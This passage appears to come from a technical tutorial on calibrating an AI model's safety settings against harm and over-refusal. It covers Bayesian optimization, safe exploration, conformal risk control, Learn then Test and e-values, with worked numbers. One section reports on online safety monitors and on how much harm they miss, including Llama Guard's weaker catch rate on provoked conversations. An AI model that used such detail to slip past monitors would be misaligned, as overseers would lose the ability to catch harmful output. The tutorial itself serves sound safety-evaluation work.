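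How the curve rises and falls is hard to estimate from eight evaluations, because with ℓ = 0.3 the whole range is only about three length scales long and contains few independent examples. The noise is just as hard to estimate from scores alone. Even if the developer ran all eight evaluations at one setting, the 95% interval for the standard error would extend from 0.66 to 2.0 times the estimate. A developer who counts replies can instead calculate most of the noise from the binomial formula, though the formula leaves out differences between training runs.

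*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes two remedies. The developer can put a prior distribution on ℓ that favours reasonable values, or average the predictions over many plausible values of ℓ. With only eight evaluations, the prior largely determines the result in both cases, so it should come from evidence such as the response curve of an earlier version of the model. If in doubt, a short length scale is safer. *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (2013) deliberately errs towards short length scales, because a model with a short length scale can still represent smooth curves.

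### Choosing the next setting

Bayesian optimization usually tests a few widely spaced settings and then uses the model to choose each further one. The most common rule is expected improvement. For a setting with predicted score μ and standard deviation σ_t, the improvement over a reference score b is the amount by which the true score exceeds b, or zero if it doesn't. Its average is

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ_t × φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ_t

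where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. A setting can have a high EI because its predicted score is high or because it is very uncertain.

After the two evaluations above, b is 64. The expected improvement is 2.9 points at t = 0.6 and 3.1 at t = 0, so of these two settings the rule favours t = 0, where the true score is only 9. The prior doesn't reflect the fact that a model with no added caution does badly. The developer can correct this by lowering the prior mean near t = 0, or can leave that end of the range out of the search.

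Noise causes a different problem if b is the best measured score. Suppose a lucky evaluation measures 80 at a setting whose true score is 71. The search then calculates improvement over 80, although no true score is above 73.5. A promising setting with a prediction of 73 and a standard deviation of 5 has an expected improvement of 0.2. A distant setting with a prediction of 60 and a standard deviation of 15 has an expected improvement of 0.6, so the search tries the distant setting next. With a more realistic b of 73, the expected improvements are 2.0 and 1.6, and the search tries the promising setting instead.

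A simple fix is to set b to the model's highest predicted score. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) found that this often made the search test clusters of similar settings and explore too little. This fix also ignores the correlation between a candidate's score and that of the current best setting. A candidate whose score would rise and fall with the best setting's is less likely to beat it.

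Their own rule, noisy expected improvement, starts by drawing a possible set of true scores for all tested settings from the Gaussian process. It treats these scores as exact, takes the highest as b, and calculates the expected improvement at each candidate. It repeats this for many draws and averages the results. This limits the influence of a lucky measurement, because in most draws the drawn score at that setting is lower than the measured one.

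Letham and colleagues compared the rule with three others on four artificial problems, with 50 evaluations per search and 100 searches per problem. The rule did best on three problems and tied for best on the fourth. But all four problems had at least two parameters, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the rule would search over one.

Noisy expected improvement also never repeats a setting, because a tested setting has an expected improvement of zero. The search can test a very close setting instead if the range is continuous, but not if it must choose from a list of eleven settings. Letham and colleagues say the rule isn't useful for such discrete problems.

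The knowledge gradient does allow repeats. It measures how much one more evaluation is expected to raise the highest predicted score anywhere in the range. Suppose the two leading settings have predictions of 72 and 70, each with an independent standard deviation of 4, and an evaluation has a standard error of 5. Testing the setting at 70 again would move its prediction by a random amount with standard deviation 16/√(16 + 25) = 2.5. Usually 72 stays ahead, but sometimes the other setting overtakes it. The average gain is

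2.5 × (φ(0.8) − 0.8 × Φ(−0.8)) = 0.3 points

Retesting the setting at 72 has the same value, because its prediction might fall below 70. If 0.3 points aren't worth another evaluation, the developer can stop.

Frazier reports that the knowledge gradient outperforms expected improvement only slightly when scores are exact, but substantially when they are noisy. Both rules are designed for a search with one evaluation left, so neither is necessarily the best choice when more remain.

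### Adding a safety limit

A developer with a limit on the harm rate can model that rate with a second Gaussian process. A setting is useful only if it meets the limit, so the developer multiplies each setting's expected improvement by the probability that it does.

For example, suppose the developer already knows that at t = 0.7 the model meets the 5% limit and refuses 20% of harmless requests. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the developer also knows the over-refusal rates at 0.5 and 0.6.

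| Setting | Predicted harm rate | Probability of meeting the limit | Reduction in over-refusal | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.5% ± 1.0 | 69% | 7 points | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.8% ± 1.2 | 7% | 12 points | 0.8 |

The developer would test 0.6 next.

The developer often can't be sure which tested settings meet the limit. Letham and colleagues therefore draw possible harm rates as well as possible scores, and in each draw, b is the best score among the settings that meet the limit. At the end, the developer can choose the setting with the best predicted score among those that have, say, a 95% probability of meeting the limit. That probability depends on the model being accurate, unlike the distribution-free guarantees in the next section. No knowledge gradient for problems with limits existed in 2017, but *A New Knowledge Gradient-based Method for Constrained Bayesian Optimization*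 (2021) proposed one.

The method doesn't fit the shared example well. An ordinary Gaussian process doesn't constrain h to fall as t rises, and it can predict negative harm rates. Modelling the log-odds instead of the rate prevents negative rates, but the counts near a low limit are still far from normally distributed. Letham and colleagues also assume that the score and the limited quantity vary independently, whereas more caution raises over-refusal and lowers harm. If h is monotone, the logistic fit or probabilistic bisection makes better use of eight evaluations.

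### When a test can do harm

If the developer tunes a filter on live traffic, even a brief trial of a bad setting can let harmful replies reach users. SafeOpt is a search method for such cases. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works and where it fails.

SafeOpt needs at least one setting that is known to be safe and an upper limit L on the slope of the curve. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends it to problems where safety and performance are separate curves. For a harm limit, each round has these steps:

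1. Calculate upper and lower bounds on harm and over-refusal at every setting.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if the upper bound on harm at a setting already in the set, plus L times the distance between them, is at most α.
3. List the safe settings that might be the best, and those at which another test might extend the safe set.
4. Test the listed setting with the widest bounds.

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) points out that with a single parameter, the safe set is an interval, and only evaluations at its endpoints can extend it.

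Suppose the developer in the shared example starts at t = 0.9 and assumes that harm changes by at most 1.5 percentage points per step of 0.1. For simplicity, let each upper bound be the measured rate plus two standard errors, and let every measurement equal the true rate. With 200 prompts, the upper bound at 0.9 is 3.2%. Adding 1.5 gives 4.7%, so 0.8 is safe to try. At 0.8 the upper bound is 4.0%, and adding 1.5 gives 5.5%, so the developer can't try 0.7 yet. With 800 prompts at 0.8, the upper bound there drops to 3.0%, and the developer can try 0.7. To move to 0.6, the right setting, the developer would need about 4,700 prompts at 0.7.

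The assumed slope matters even more than the number of prompts. The true curve changes by at most 1.5 points per step from 0.6 upwards, but by 6 points between 0.2 and 0.3. If the developer assumed 6 points per step to be safe across the whole range, the search could never leave 0.9, because 1.5 + 6 is already more than 5. If the developer assumed 0.5 points per step, they would wrongly conclude from a precise measurement of 3% at 0.7 that harm at 0.5 is at most 4%, when it is 7%.

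Calculating valid bounds also requires an assumption about smoothness, in the form of an upper limit on the curve's norm, which grows as the curve becomes larger or more wiggly. Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to derive this limit from ordinary knowledge about a problem, and the implementations of SafeOpt they knew of used rules of thumb instead. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial curve with each of three kinds of bound, always using a correct limit on the slope.

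| How the bounds were calculated | Runs that tested an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations, a common rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| Formula with the norm set too low | 1,338 |
| Formula with the correct norm | 0 |

The last two versions were supposed to fail in at most 1% of runs. With the wrong norm, the failure rate was 13%.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative that decides which settings are safe using only the measured values, the largest possible measurement error and the slope limit. The Gaussian process only helps choose among the safe settings. If the error and slope limits are correct, the search never tests an unsafe setting. But a rate measured on 200 replies has no useful maximum error, since even a model with a 7% harm rate could, in rare cases, produce no harmful replies. For a language model, the guarantee would therefore hold only with high probability,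 and the developer would still have to know the slope limit.

*RCDS-S*, by Zhang, Song and Huang, deals with these problems in tuning particle accelerators. An accelerator's performance drifts over time, and operators want to correct it without interrupting the scientists who are using the beam. The method adjusts the settings along one direction at a time. From each earlier measurement, it calculates the worst value that the slope limit allows at a new setting. It then calculates the probability that the new measurement will stay within the safety threshold, treating older measurements as less certain because of the drift. Among the settings with a probability of at least, for example, 90%, it tests the one that extends the explored range the most. After each test it fits a parabola, and it stops when the parabola locates the best setting precisely enough.

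In simulation, the method followed the drift and kept the tested settings well below the threshold. A test on a real storage ring gave similar results with more scatter. Zhang and colleagues stress that the method's safety depends on good values for the slope limit and the drift rate, which they take from past data or extra scans. Fiedler and colleagues object that when no unsafe test is acceptable, estimating the slope is itself a problem, because every measurement used to estimate it must also be safe. A language model developer can avoid this by measuring the slope offline, but real users may send different requests from those in the test set, so the live curve could be steeper.

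According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), SafeOpt also uses evaluations to extend the safe set in directions that can't contain the best setting. In the example, it might try to extend the safe set upward from 0.9 even though only lower settings can reduce over-refusal. König and colleagues build on a method that tests the edge of the safe set only when a promising setting lies beyond it.

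*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also applies safe exploration to training. It requires every version of the model run during training to meet the harm limit, because people may see the replies. Its method stayed within the limit throughout. A method with an adaptive penalty weight came closer to the best possible reward but repeatedly crossed the limit. Halving the allowed error multiplies the bound on the number of human judgements needed for the guarantee by between 128 and 256.

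### An automated search over guardrails

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested an automated search over safety measures for the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. Four optional safety instructions could each be on or off, and a harm classifier had three modes, which gave 48 configurations. Abdulkadir tested all of them on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests. The search program Optuna then ran 24 trials over the same configurations with only ten prompts of each kind. Abdulkadir retested the five best on all 50 prompts of each kind.

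The best configuration from the search performed about as well as the best from the full grid, or slightly better. Abdulkadir reports that the search needed about a tenth as many evaluations, but this is true only of the 24 short trials, which took 720 replies compared with 7,200 for the grid. Retesting the top five configurations took another 750, so the whole procedure used about a fifth as many replies as the grid.

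The study doesn't show that Optuna's choices were responsible for the saving, which may come entirely from using short trials to make a shortlist. Twenty-four different configurations picked at random would include at least one of the best five 98% of the time.

The scores were also noisy. With ten prompts, a success rate of 44% has a standard error of 16 points. Even in the full grid, the drop in malware success from 48% without a filter to 38% with the "strict" filter is only about one standard error of the difference, if the two results are independent. The "strict" filter blocks less than the "mild" one because it requires a harm score of 0.8 to block, instead of 0.5.

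The judging is a more serious problem, because the same classifier was both the filter and the judge. With the mild filter, the system replaced every reply that scored 0.5 or more with a standard refusal, yet the judge still counted about 90% of jailbreaks as successful. If the judge used the same cut-off, every reply it counted as a success was one of these refusals. A refusal could score that high because the classifier scores the request and the reply together, so a harmful request can raise the score of a harmless reply.

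The configurations combine separate options, and no single number varies smoothly from one configuration to the next. The study therefore supports screening candidates with a small test and then running a larger test on the best ones, but it doesn't provide evidence for Gaussian processes or any other method of searching along a single parameter.

### An evenly spaced grid

With a single control, the developer can also test evenly spaced settings and smooth the results. This doesn't require a rule for choosing the next setting, and all the evaluations can run at once. In the shared example, the parabola fitted to such a grid found the peak far more reliably than golden section search, although a parabola happens to fit S well.

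A Gaussian process can smooth the scores without assuming a parabola. With evaluations from 0.2 to 0.9, a standard error of 5 points and a length scale of 0.3, it reduces the uncertainty at 0.6 to about 3 points. Running the evaluation at 0.6 three times would have a similar effect, but would give no information about the rest of the curve. With a length scale of 0.1, the uncertainty only drops to about 4.6 points, because the neighbouring scores are less informative about the score at 0.6.

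Choosing settings adaptively helps more when the good settings are a small part of a long range. Suppose a steering strength can go from 0 to 20 and only a band 3 wide works well. A grid of 20 evaluations puts two or three in that band. The developer could instead spread eight evaluations evenly over the range, so that at least one lands in the band, and run the other twelve there. But with only eight evaluations in total, covering the range uses all of them.

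Adaptive search also becomes more valuable with several controls. A grid of eight settings for each of six controls has 262,144 combinations. Letham and colleagues tuned six parameters of a ranking system at Facebook by testing 31 spread-out combinations and then three chosen by noisy expected improvement. According to their fitted model, one of those three met the limit and did better than the existing system and all 31 earlier combinations. If a bad setting can harm users, the developer can't test an evenly spaced grid and has to work outwards from a safe setting.

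A two-stage plan is enough for tuning one control offline with eight evaluations. The developer tests five or six evenly spaced settings, fits a smooth curve to the results, and uses the remaining evaluations at or near the predicted best setting.

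## Choosing a setting with a guaranteed error rate

A search only estimates the right setting, and the estimate can easily be a little too low. A developer with a firm limit may instead want a proven bound on harm, which ordinary tuning doesn't give. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) call grid search and Bayesian optimization "best-effort" methods, because they can select a setting that merely had lucky results.

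The error rate can be guaranteed on average or with high probability. Suppose many developers each draw their own test prompts and choose a setting by the same rule. The average guarantee means that the harm rate averaged over these developers is at most α, though some of them may end up well above it. The high-probability guarantee means that at least a share 1 − δ of them choose a setting whose harm rate is at most α, where δ is commonly 5%. Neither guarantee requires the response curve to be logistic or to follow any other particular formula.

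### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove the average promise for a simple rule. The developer tests the same n prompts at every setting. Let R(t) be their average loss at setting t, where a harmful reply has a loss of 1 and any other reply 0, and let B be the largest possible loss, here 1. The rule chooses the lowest setting with

(n × R(t) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

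This amounts to adding one imaginary prompt with the worst possible result. With 200 prompts and a limit of 5%, (harmful replies + 1) / 201 must be at most 0.05, so at most 9 replies can be harmful.

The proof treats the next user's request as prompt number n + 1. If the developer could also see the loss on that request, they could find t′, the lowest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 prompts is at most α. The proof assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The next request is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at t′ is at most α. The developer can't calculate t′, but the rule never chooses a setting below it, because it gives the next request the highest possible loss. If a higher setting never increases the loss on any prompt, the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most α.

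Only this last step uses monotonicity, which must hold for every prompt, not just on average. A cut-off on a fixed score meets this condition, but steering may not, because a model can refuse a request at one strength and fulfil it at a higher one even while h(t) falls. When the condition holds, bisection finds the chosen setting, as *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) points out.

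Suppose the control in the shared example is a cut-off and the developer has stored scores for 200 harmful prompts. The rule then chooses 0.6 about 49% of the time and 0.7 about 33% of the time. About 10% of the time it chooses 0.5 or lower, where at least 7% of harmful requests succeed. The guarantee still holds because the harm rate averaged over all these outcomes is about 4%, but about one developer in ten exceeds the limit. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expectation in the guarantee is "over both the calibration data" and the test point.

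Real data show the same spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the rule to a program that marks polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels it missed. In each of 1,000 random splits, they calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on another 781. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits had miss rates above 10%, though part of this scatter comes from the limited number of test images.

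### Learn then Test

The high-probability promise requires an upper confidence bound. At 95% confidence, this is the highest true rate that would produce as few harmful replies as were observed, or fewer, at least 5% of the time. A result of 9 harmful replies out of 200 passes conformal risk control, but its bound is nearly 8%, so the true rate could still be 7%. The bound is 5.2% for 5 harmful replies and 4.5% for 4, so the developer can accept at most 4 to keep it under 5%.

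*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a hypothesis test, which assumes that a setting is unsafe until the data refute it. The p-value is the probability of seeing no more harmful replies than were observed if the true rate were exactly at the limit. For 200 replies, it is 2.6% if 4 are harmful and 6.2% if 5 are. The paper's Hoeffding–Bentkus bound also works for graded losses between 0 and 1, but it is looser and accepts a setting with at most 3 harmful replies out of 200. The exact binomial probability is therefore the better choice for yes-or-no verdicts.

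Testing several settings raises the risk that an unsafe one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing δ by the number of settings. With eleven settings, each needs a p-value below 0.45%, which allows at most 2 harmful replies out of 200.

Testing in a fixed order avoids this correction. The developer starts at the most cautious setting, moves to less cautious settings one at a time, and stops at the first one that fails its test. The developer can certify an unsafe setting only if they certify the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. They can therefore use the full 5% at every step. The developer has to choose the order before looking at the results. After the tests, they can pick any certified setting, such as the one with the least over-refusal, even if they measured over-refusal in the same evaluations.

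The table compares several plans on the shared example. "Stored" means the control is a cut-off and the developer can recount the same prompts at every setting. "Fresh" means new prompts for each setting. The last column excludes cases where no setting passes.

| Plan | 0.5 or lower | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 or 1.0 | None | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, 200 stored | 10% | 49% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 16% |
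| Learn then Test, 200 stored | 0% | 5% | 23% | 35% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Learn then Test, 8 × 200 fresh, from 1.0 | 0% | 1% | 13% | 35% | 46% | 5% | 37% |
| Learn then Test, 4 × 400 fresh, from 0.9 | 0% | 5% | 49% | 39% | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| Learn then Test, 1,600 stored | 0% | 22% | 77% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 19% |

With the same 200 stored prompts, Learn then Test gives the stronger guarantee and almost never exceeds the limit, but it doubles the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The third plan does worst because a safe setting can fail its test by chance, which ends the search. For example, the true rate of harmful replies at t = 0.8 is 2%, but 200 prompts produce more than 4 harmful replies 37% of the time. Testing fewer settings with more prompts each helps a good deal if the developer has a reason to start at 0.9 that doesn't come from these prompts.

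Even with a large evaluation budget, the developer will rarely certify a setting of 0.6. To have an 80% chance of certifying a setting, the developer needs about 630 prompts at 0.7, where the true error rate is 3%, but more than 11,000 at 0.6, where it is 4.5%.

### The fewest prompts that can certify a limit

The smallest possible test is one in which no reply is harmful. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of n harmless replies in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence this has to be at most 0.05, so

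n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.95 = 58.4

and the developer needs 59 prompts. With fewer than that, no result can certify a limit of 5%. At 90% confidence the minimum is 45. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts, roughly three divided by the limit.

A model can easily fail a 59-prompt test through bad luck, because a single harmful reply is enough to fail it. A model with a true harmful-reply rate of 1% passes only 55% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% passes only 17% of the time. Allowing one harmful reply raises the minimum to 93 prompts. The minimum is 124 for two, 153 for three and 181 for four.

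### Harm that comes in degrees

All these counts treat a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as equally harmful. If the judge gives graded scores, the developer can also limit the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss among, for instance, the worst 10% of cases. This adds nothing with yes-or-no verdicts, because the harm rate already determines that average. A harm rate of 4.5%, for example, always gives 45% over the worst 10%. Yeh and colleagues extend conformal risk control to this measure, with a guarantee that holds without a confidence level, provided the loss is monotone.

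Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use an upper confidence bound instead. Their system generates several replies to a prompt and keeps those that a scoring model rates below a cut-off. The loss is the worst human rating among the replies it keeps. Raising the cut-off can only add replies, so the loss is monotone even if the scoring model ranks replies badly. They choose the highest cut-off for which the upper bound is below the limit at that cut-off and all lower ones. They claim finite-sample guarantees in the introduction, but their main theorem relies on a normal approximation and guarantees the limit only asymptotically, as the number of prompts grows. The approximation is worst when harm is rare and the test is small.

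### Checking the evidence as it arrives

Suppose the developer tests one setting, checks the p-value after every reply, and stops as soon as it drops below 5%. Each check gives an unsafe setting another chance to pass. If the true rate is barely above 5%, the probability of certifying the setting within 200 replies is about 12%, and it keeps growing with more replies.

E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the setting is unsafe. The developer can build one like a series of bets. It starts at 1, and the developer chooses a guess q for the harm rate, somewhere below the limit. Each harmless reply multiplies the e-value by (1 − q)/(1 − α), and each harmful reply multiplies it by q/α. With q = 2% and α = 5%, these factors are 1.032 and 0.4. If the true rate is 5%, the average factor is

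0.95 × 1.032 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1

and if the true rate is higher, the average factor is below 1. According to a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the probability that such a product ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The developer can therefore check after every reply and certify the setting once the e-value reaches 20.

Being able to look at the results during the test can require more replies. If none are harmful, the e-value reaches 20 after 97 replies, whereas the fixed test needs 59. Setting q = 0 would reduce the 97 to 59, but a single harmful reply would then set the e-value to zero permanently. The developer can change q during the test, as long as each new guess depends only on earlier replies.

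Adaptive Learn then Test keeps an e-value for every setting and uses the evidence so far to decide where to test next. Farzaneh and Simeone present it as a way to reduce the number of labelled examples. In the shared example, the developer again works down from 1.0 but now stays at each setting until its e-value reaches 20. This takes on average about 140 replies at 1.0, 180 at 0.9 and 250 at 0.8 with q = 2%, and 610 at 0.7 with q = 3%, for a total of about 1,180. By a rough calculation, the developer certifies 0.7 within 1,600 replies more than 80% of the time, compared with only 14% for eight fixed evaluations of 200. The adaptive method does better because it uses few replies on clear cases and keeps testing a promising setting after a few unlucky replies.

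The developer can also test a promising setting first instead of following a fixed order. The Bonferroni correction then raises the target from 20 to 220, and certifying 0.7 takes about 1,100 replies on average. Testing the settings in order from 1.0 takes only slightly more, so skipping ahead saves few replies here.

According to *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), the e-values that certify a valid conformal risk control rule also show where that rule can be improved. The method still assumes exchangeable prompts and a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious.

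### Curves that turn back

Without monotonicity, conformal risk control can fail badly. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a case in which m settings all have the same unsafe harm rate p, and only the most cautious setting is harmless. The results at different settings are independent. If an unsafe setting passes with probability q, the average harm rate of the chosen setting is

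p × (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)

If an unsafe setting has a harm rate of p = 7% and passes with at most 9 harmful replies to 200 prompts, its chance of passing, q, is 10%. With ten unsafe settings, the average harm rate is 4.6%, which is within a limit of 5%. With a hundred, it rises to 7%, because at least one unsafe setting almost always passes and the rule takes the boldest setting that passes.

Searching from cautious to bold settings greatly reduces this problem. The harmless setting passes, and the search goes wrong only if the next one passes too, which happens 10% of the time however many unsafe settings there are. But the search stops at the first setting that fails, so it misses any acceptable settings beyond that point. If the true harm rates were 2% at 0.8, 9% at 0.7 and 4% at 0.6, it would normally settle on 0.8 and never test 0.6. In the earlier steering example, where refusal collapses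 at high strength, a search from the strongest setting down would fail its first test and certify nothing. Stopping early can make the developer miss a usable setting, but it doesn't put a false guarantee on a bad one.

Learn then Test already works in this direction and doesn't need monotonicity, because its proof holds for any testing order fixed in advance. A developer who doesn't know where the safe region is can start from several settings and divide δ among them.

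In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use Learn then Test to choose a confidence threshold. Misleading text in a prompt often does the most damage in a model's later layers, so they let the model answer from an earlier layer once its confidence passes the threshold. If no layer is confident enough, the model answers without the extra text. The loss is the model's error with the text minus its error without it. They chose Learn then Test because this loss isn't monotone in the threshold. Across nine tasks, they report control of the risk and a speed-up of more than 50% over earlier approaches.

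The loss in that experiment can be negative, when the text helps, but the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work replaced negative losses with zero. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the range from −1 to 1 onto the range from 0 to 1, which preserves the benefit of helpful text. But rescaling makes small tests weaker. A limit of 5% becomes 52.5%, and a setting with a loss of exactly zero on every prompt would need about 1,800 prompts to pass, instead of 59. The method therefore suits automatic scoring of many prompts better than evaluations that can be run only a few times.

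### Replacing monotonicity with other assumptions

Several papers from 2026 try to keep the guarantee on average harm when harm can both rise and fall as the setting increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. Monotonicity makes the choice of setting stable, and that stability makes the bound on harm hold. Other sources of stability can therefore replace monotonicity.

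Prinster and colleagues choose the boldest setting that passes the conformal rule along with every more cautious setting. They prove that the average harm is at most α + Kε, where K is the most that the loss on any prompt can change per unit of the control, and ε is how far the chosen setting moves on average when one prompt replaces another. The result suits graded losses that change gradually. It doesn't help with yes-or-no verdicts, because the loss on a prompt jumps from 1 to 0 at some setting, so no finite K exists.

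Their main method, conformal policy control, avoids this by applying the control to the probability of each reply and leaving its loss fixed. It gives each reply the lower of the optimised model's probability and the safe model's probability times a cap, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In an invented example, the safe model refuses 90% of the time, answers helpfully 9% of the time and gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. The optimised model's figures are 20%, 60% and 20%.

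| Cap | Refusal | Helpful answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 4 | 33% | 60% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

With a limit of 5%, the best cap is 2, which gives five times as many helpful answers as the safe model. The developer doesn't know the true harm rate at each cap, so they estimate it by reweighting judged replies from the safe model, with an allowance for the next reply. They raise the cap from near zero and stop before the estimate first exceeds the limit, α. If the safe model gives harmful answers only 1% of the time, 200 stored replies contain about two harmful ones, so the estimate depends on very few examples of harm.

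The probabilities change smoothly with the cap by construction, so the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how harm responds. The average harm is at most α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε, where ε is now the average relative change in the cap when one observation is replaced. If the cap typically moves by 2%, a 5% limit gives a bound of 6.9%. The bound also requires that the safe model already meets the limit. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights because the exact ones take too long to compute, so the proof doesn't fully cover the program they ran.

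The search from cautious to bold was tested on medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. It set a threshold, and every claim with a confidence score below it was removed. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which can rise or fall as the threshold increases. Over 25 random splits, the average loss was at or below every target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, and often many more, though Learn then Test gives a stronger guarantee.

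Conformal policy control was also tested on two other kinds of problem. In the first, a program chose which data to learn from, and the method held the rate of forbidden choices at the target of 20% on three datasets. In the second, a small language model designed artificial sequences that imitate proteins. Without a limit on the rate of rule-breaking designs, more than 80% soon broke the rules. With a limit somewhat above 60%, the model found slightly better designs, probably because it wasted fewer trials. These experiments support the method, but their limits are far looser than the 5% in the shared example, and none measured harmful replies.

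Aldirawi and colleagues assume neither smoothness nor stability. They lower the limit by a correction that covers the luck involved in choosing among m settings:

D = √(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n × ln(2m)))

They also prove that the excess harm can be of this order for this selection rule. With eleven settings and 200 prompts, D is 10 percentage points, twice the 5% limit, so the method can't be used. With 1,600 stored prompts at every setting, D falls to 3.6 points, and subtracting it from the limit leaves 1.4%. Only t = 1.0 has a true harm rate that low, and there the model refuses 55% of harmless requests.

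The paper's first experiment used artificial data, with 10,000 examples, 100 settings and a target of 15%. The ordinary conformal rule exceeded the target in 10.5% of 400 repetitions, a version corrected for instability in 3%, and the paper's method in none. The second experiment used an object detector, with 2,500 images, 200 settings and a target of 33%. The ordinary rule exceeded the target in about 48% of 3,000 splits and the paper's method in about 1%. The ordinary rule's guarantee covers only the average, which was close to the target, so the 48% figure doesn't show that the guarantee failed.

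The second experiment also didn't meet the theory's conditions. D was 3.75 points, so the lowered limit was about 29%. The theory requires the final setting to be safe, but its measured loss was about 32%. Aldirawi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established this condition. The method's average loss of 31% suggests that it often found no setting below the lowered limit and used the final one instead.

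### Monitoring replies as they appear

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared both guarantees in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, using a monitor that checks a model's output step by step. A second model scores each step for safety, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score drops below a threshold. The main experiments limited the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe outputs that the monitor interrupts. This rate never falls as the threshold rises, so conformal risk control and upper confidence bounds both apply. Schirmer and colleagues also tested two monitors that use e-values and estimate a separate distribution of scores for each step.

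On mathematical problems, the monitor had to catch wrong solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Both threshold methods met their guarantees over ten runs. As expected, conformal risk control caught more errors than the upper-bound method. One of the e-value monitors exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral when the limit was 5% or 10%. Errors in the estimated distributions may be the cause, because they can push an e-value's average under the hypothesis being tested above 1, which makes the e-value invalid. The e-value monitors caught more wrong solutions overall, but much later than the threshold methods, which raised the alarm about halfway through a solution.

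All the monitors also kept false alarms under control on two sets of harmful conversations, but the share of harmful outputs they caught depended heavily on the scoring model. Monitors using a scorer trained for the task caught close to 100%, while those using Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught less than 80% in conversations where people had tried to provoke harm. On the mathematical problems, replacing the scoring model with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, reduced the share of errors caught from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%. A monitor with a guaranteed false-alarm rate may therefore still miss much of the harm. To limit missed harm, the developer has to calibrate the threshold on it instead and accept whatever false-alarm rate results.

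### What the guarantee depends on

The proofs assume that deployment requests come from the same population as the test prompts. Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025), in *Conformal Calibration*, call these conditions "nominal" and warn that a change in them can break the guarantee. Learn then Test also requires independent prompts. If 200 prompts consist of 40 requests, each worded five ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a request, the test provides only as much evidence as 40 independent prompts. That is too little to certify a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, even if no reply is harmful.

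The guarantee also covers only what the judge counts as harm. If the judge misses four in ten harmful replies and raises no false alarms, a certified limit of 5% allows a true rate of up to 8.3%. Chen and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on human ratings, which are expensive. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a cheaper method, prediction-powered inference, in which people check only some of the replies. The developer takes the judge's average over all replies and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's on the checked ones. If the judge flags 4% of 5,000 replies, and people flag one percentage point more than the judge does on a checked sample of 300, the corrected rate is 5%. The certificate must then allow for error in that one-point difference, which is estimated from only 300 replies.

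The same statistics apply to controls that act during training, as Simeone and colleagues note. But working down from 1.0 to 0.7 takes four training runs, and finding out that 0.6 fails takes a fifth. The certificate also covers only the trained model that passed the test, not the setting. If runs at the same setting typically differ by 2 points, as in the earlier example, a model retrained at t = 0.7 would exceed the 5% limit about one time in six.

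## Whether the chosen setting holds after the search

The best score in a search is usually higher than the chosen setting's true performance. Every score contains random error, and a setting is more likely to be chosen if the error raises its score. Suppose eight settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The largest of eight standard normal values averages 1.42, so the best score is about 7 points too high on average, even though no single evaluation is biased.

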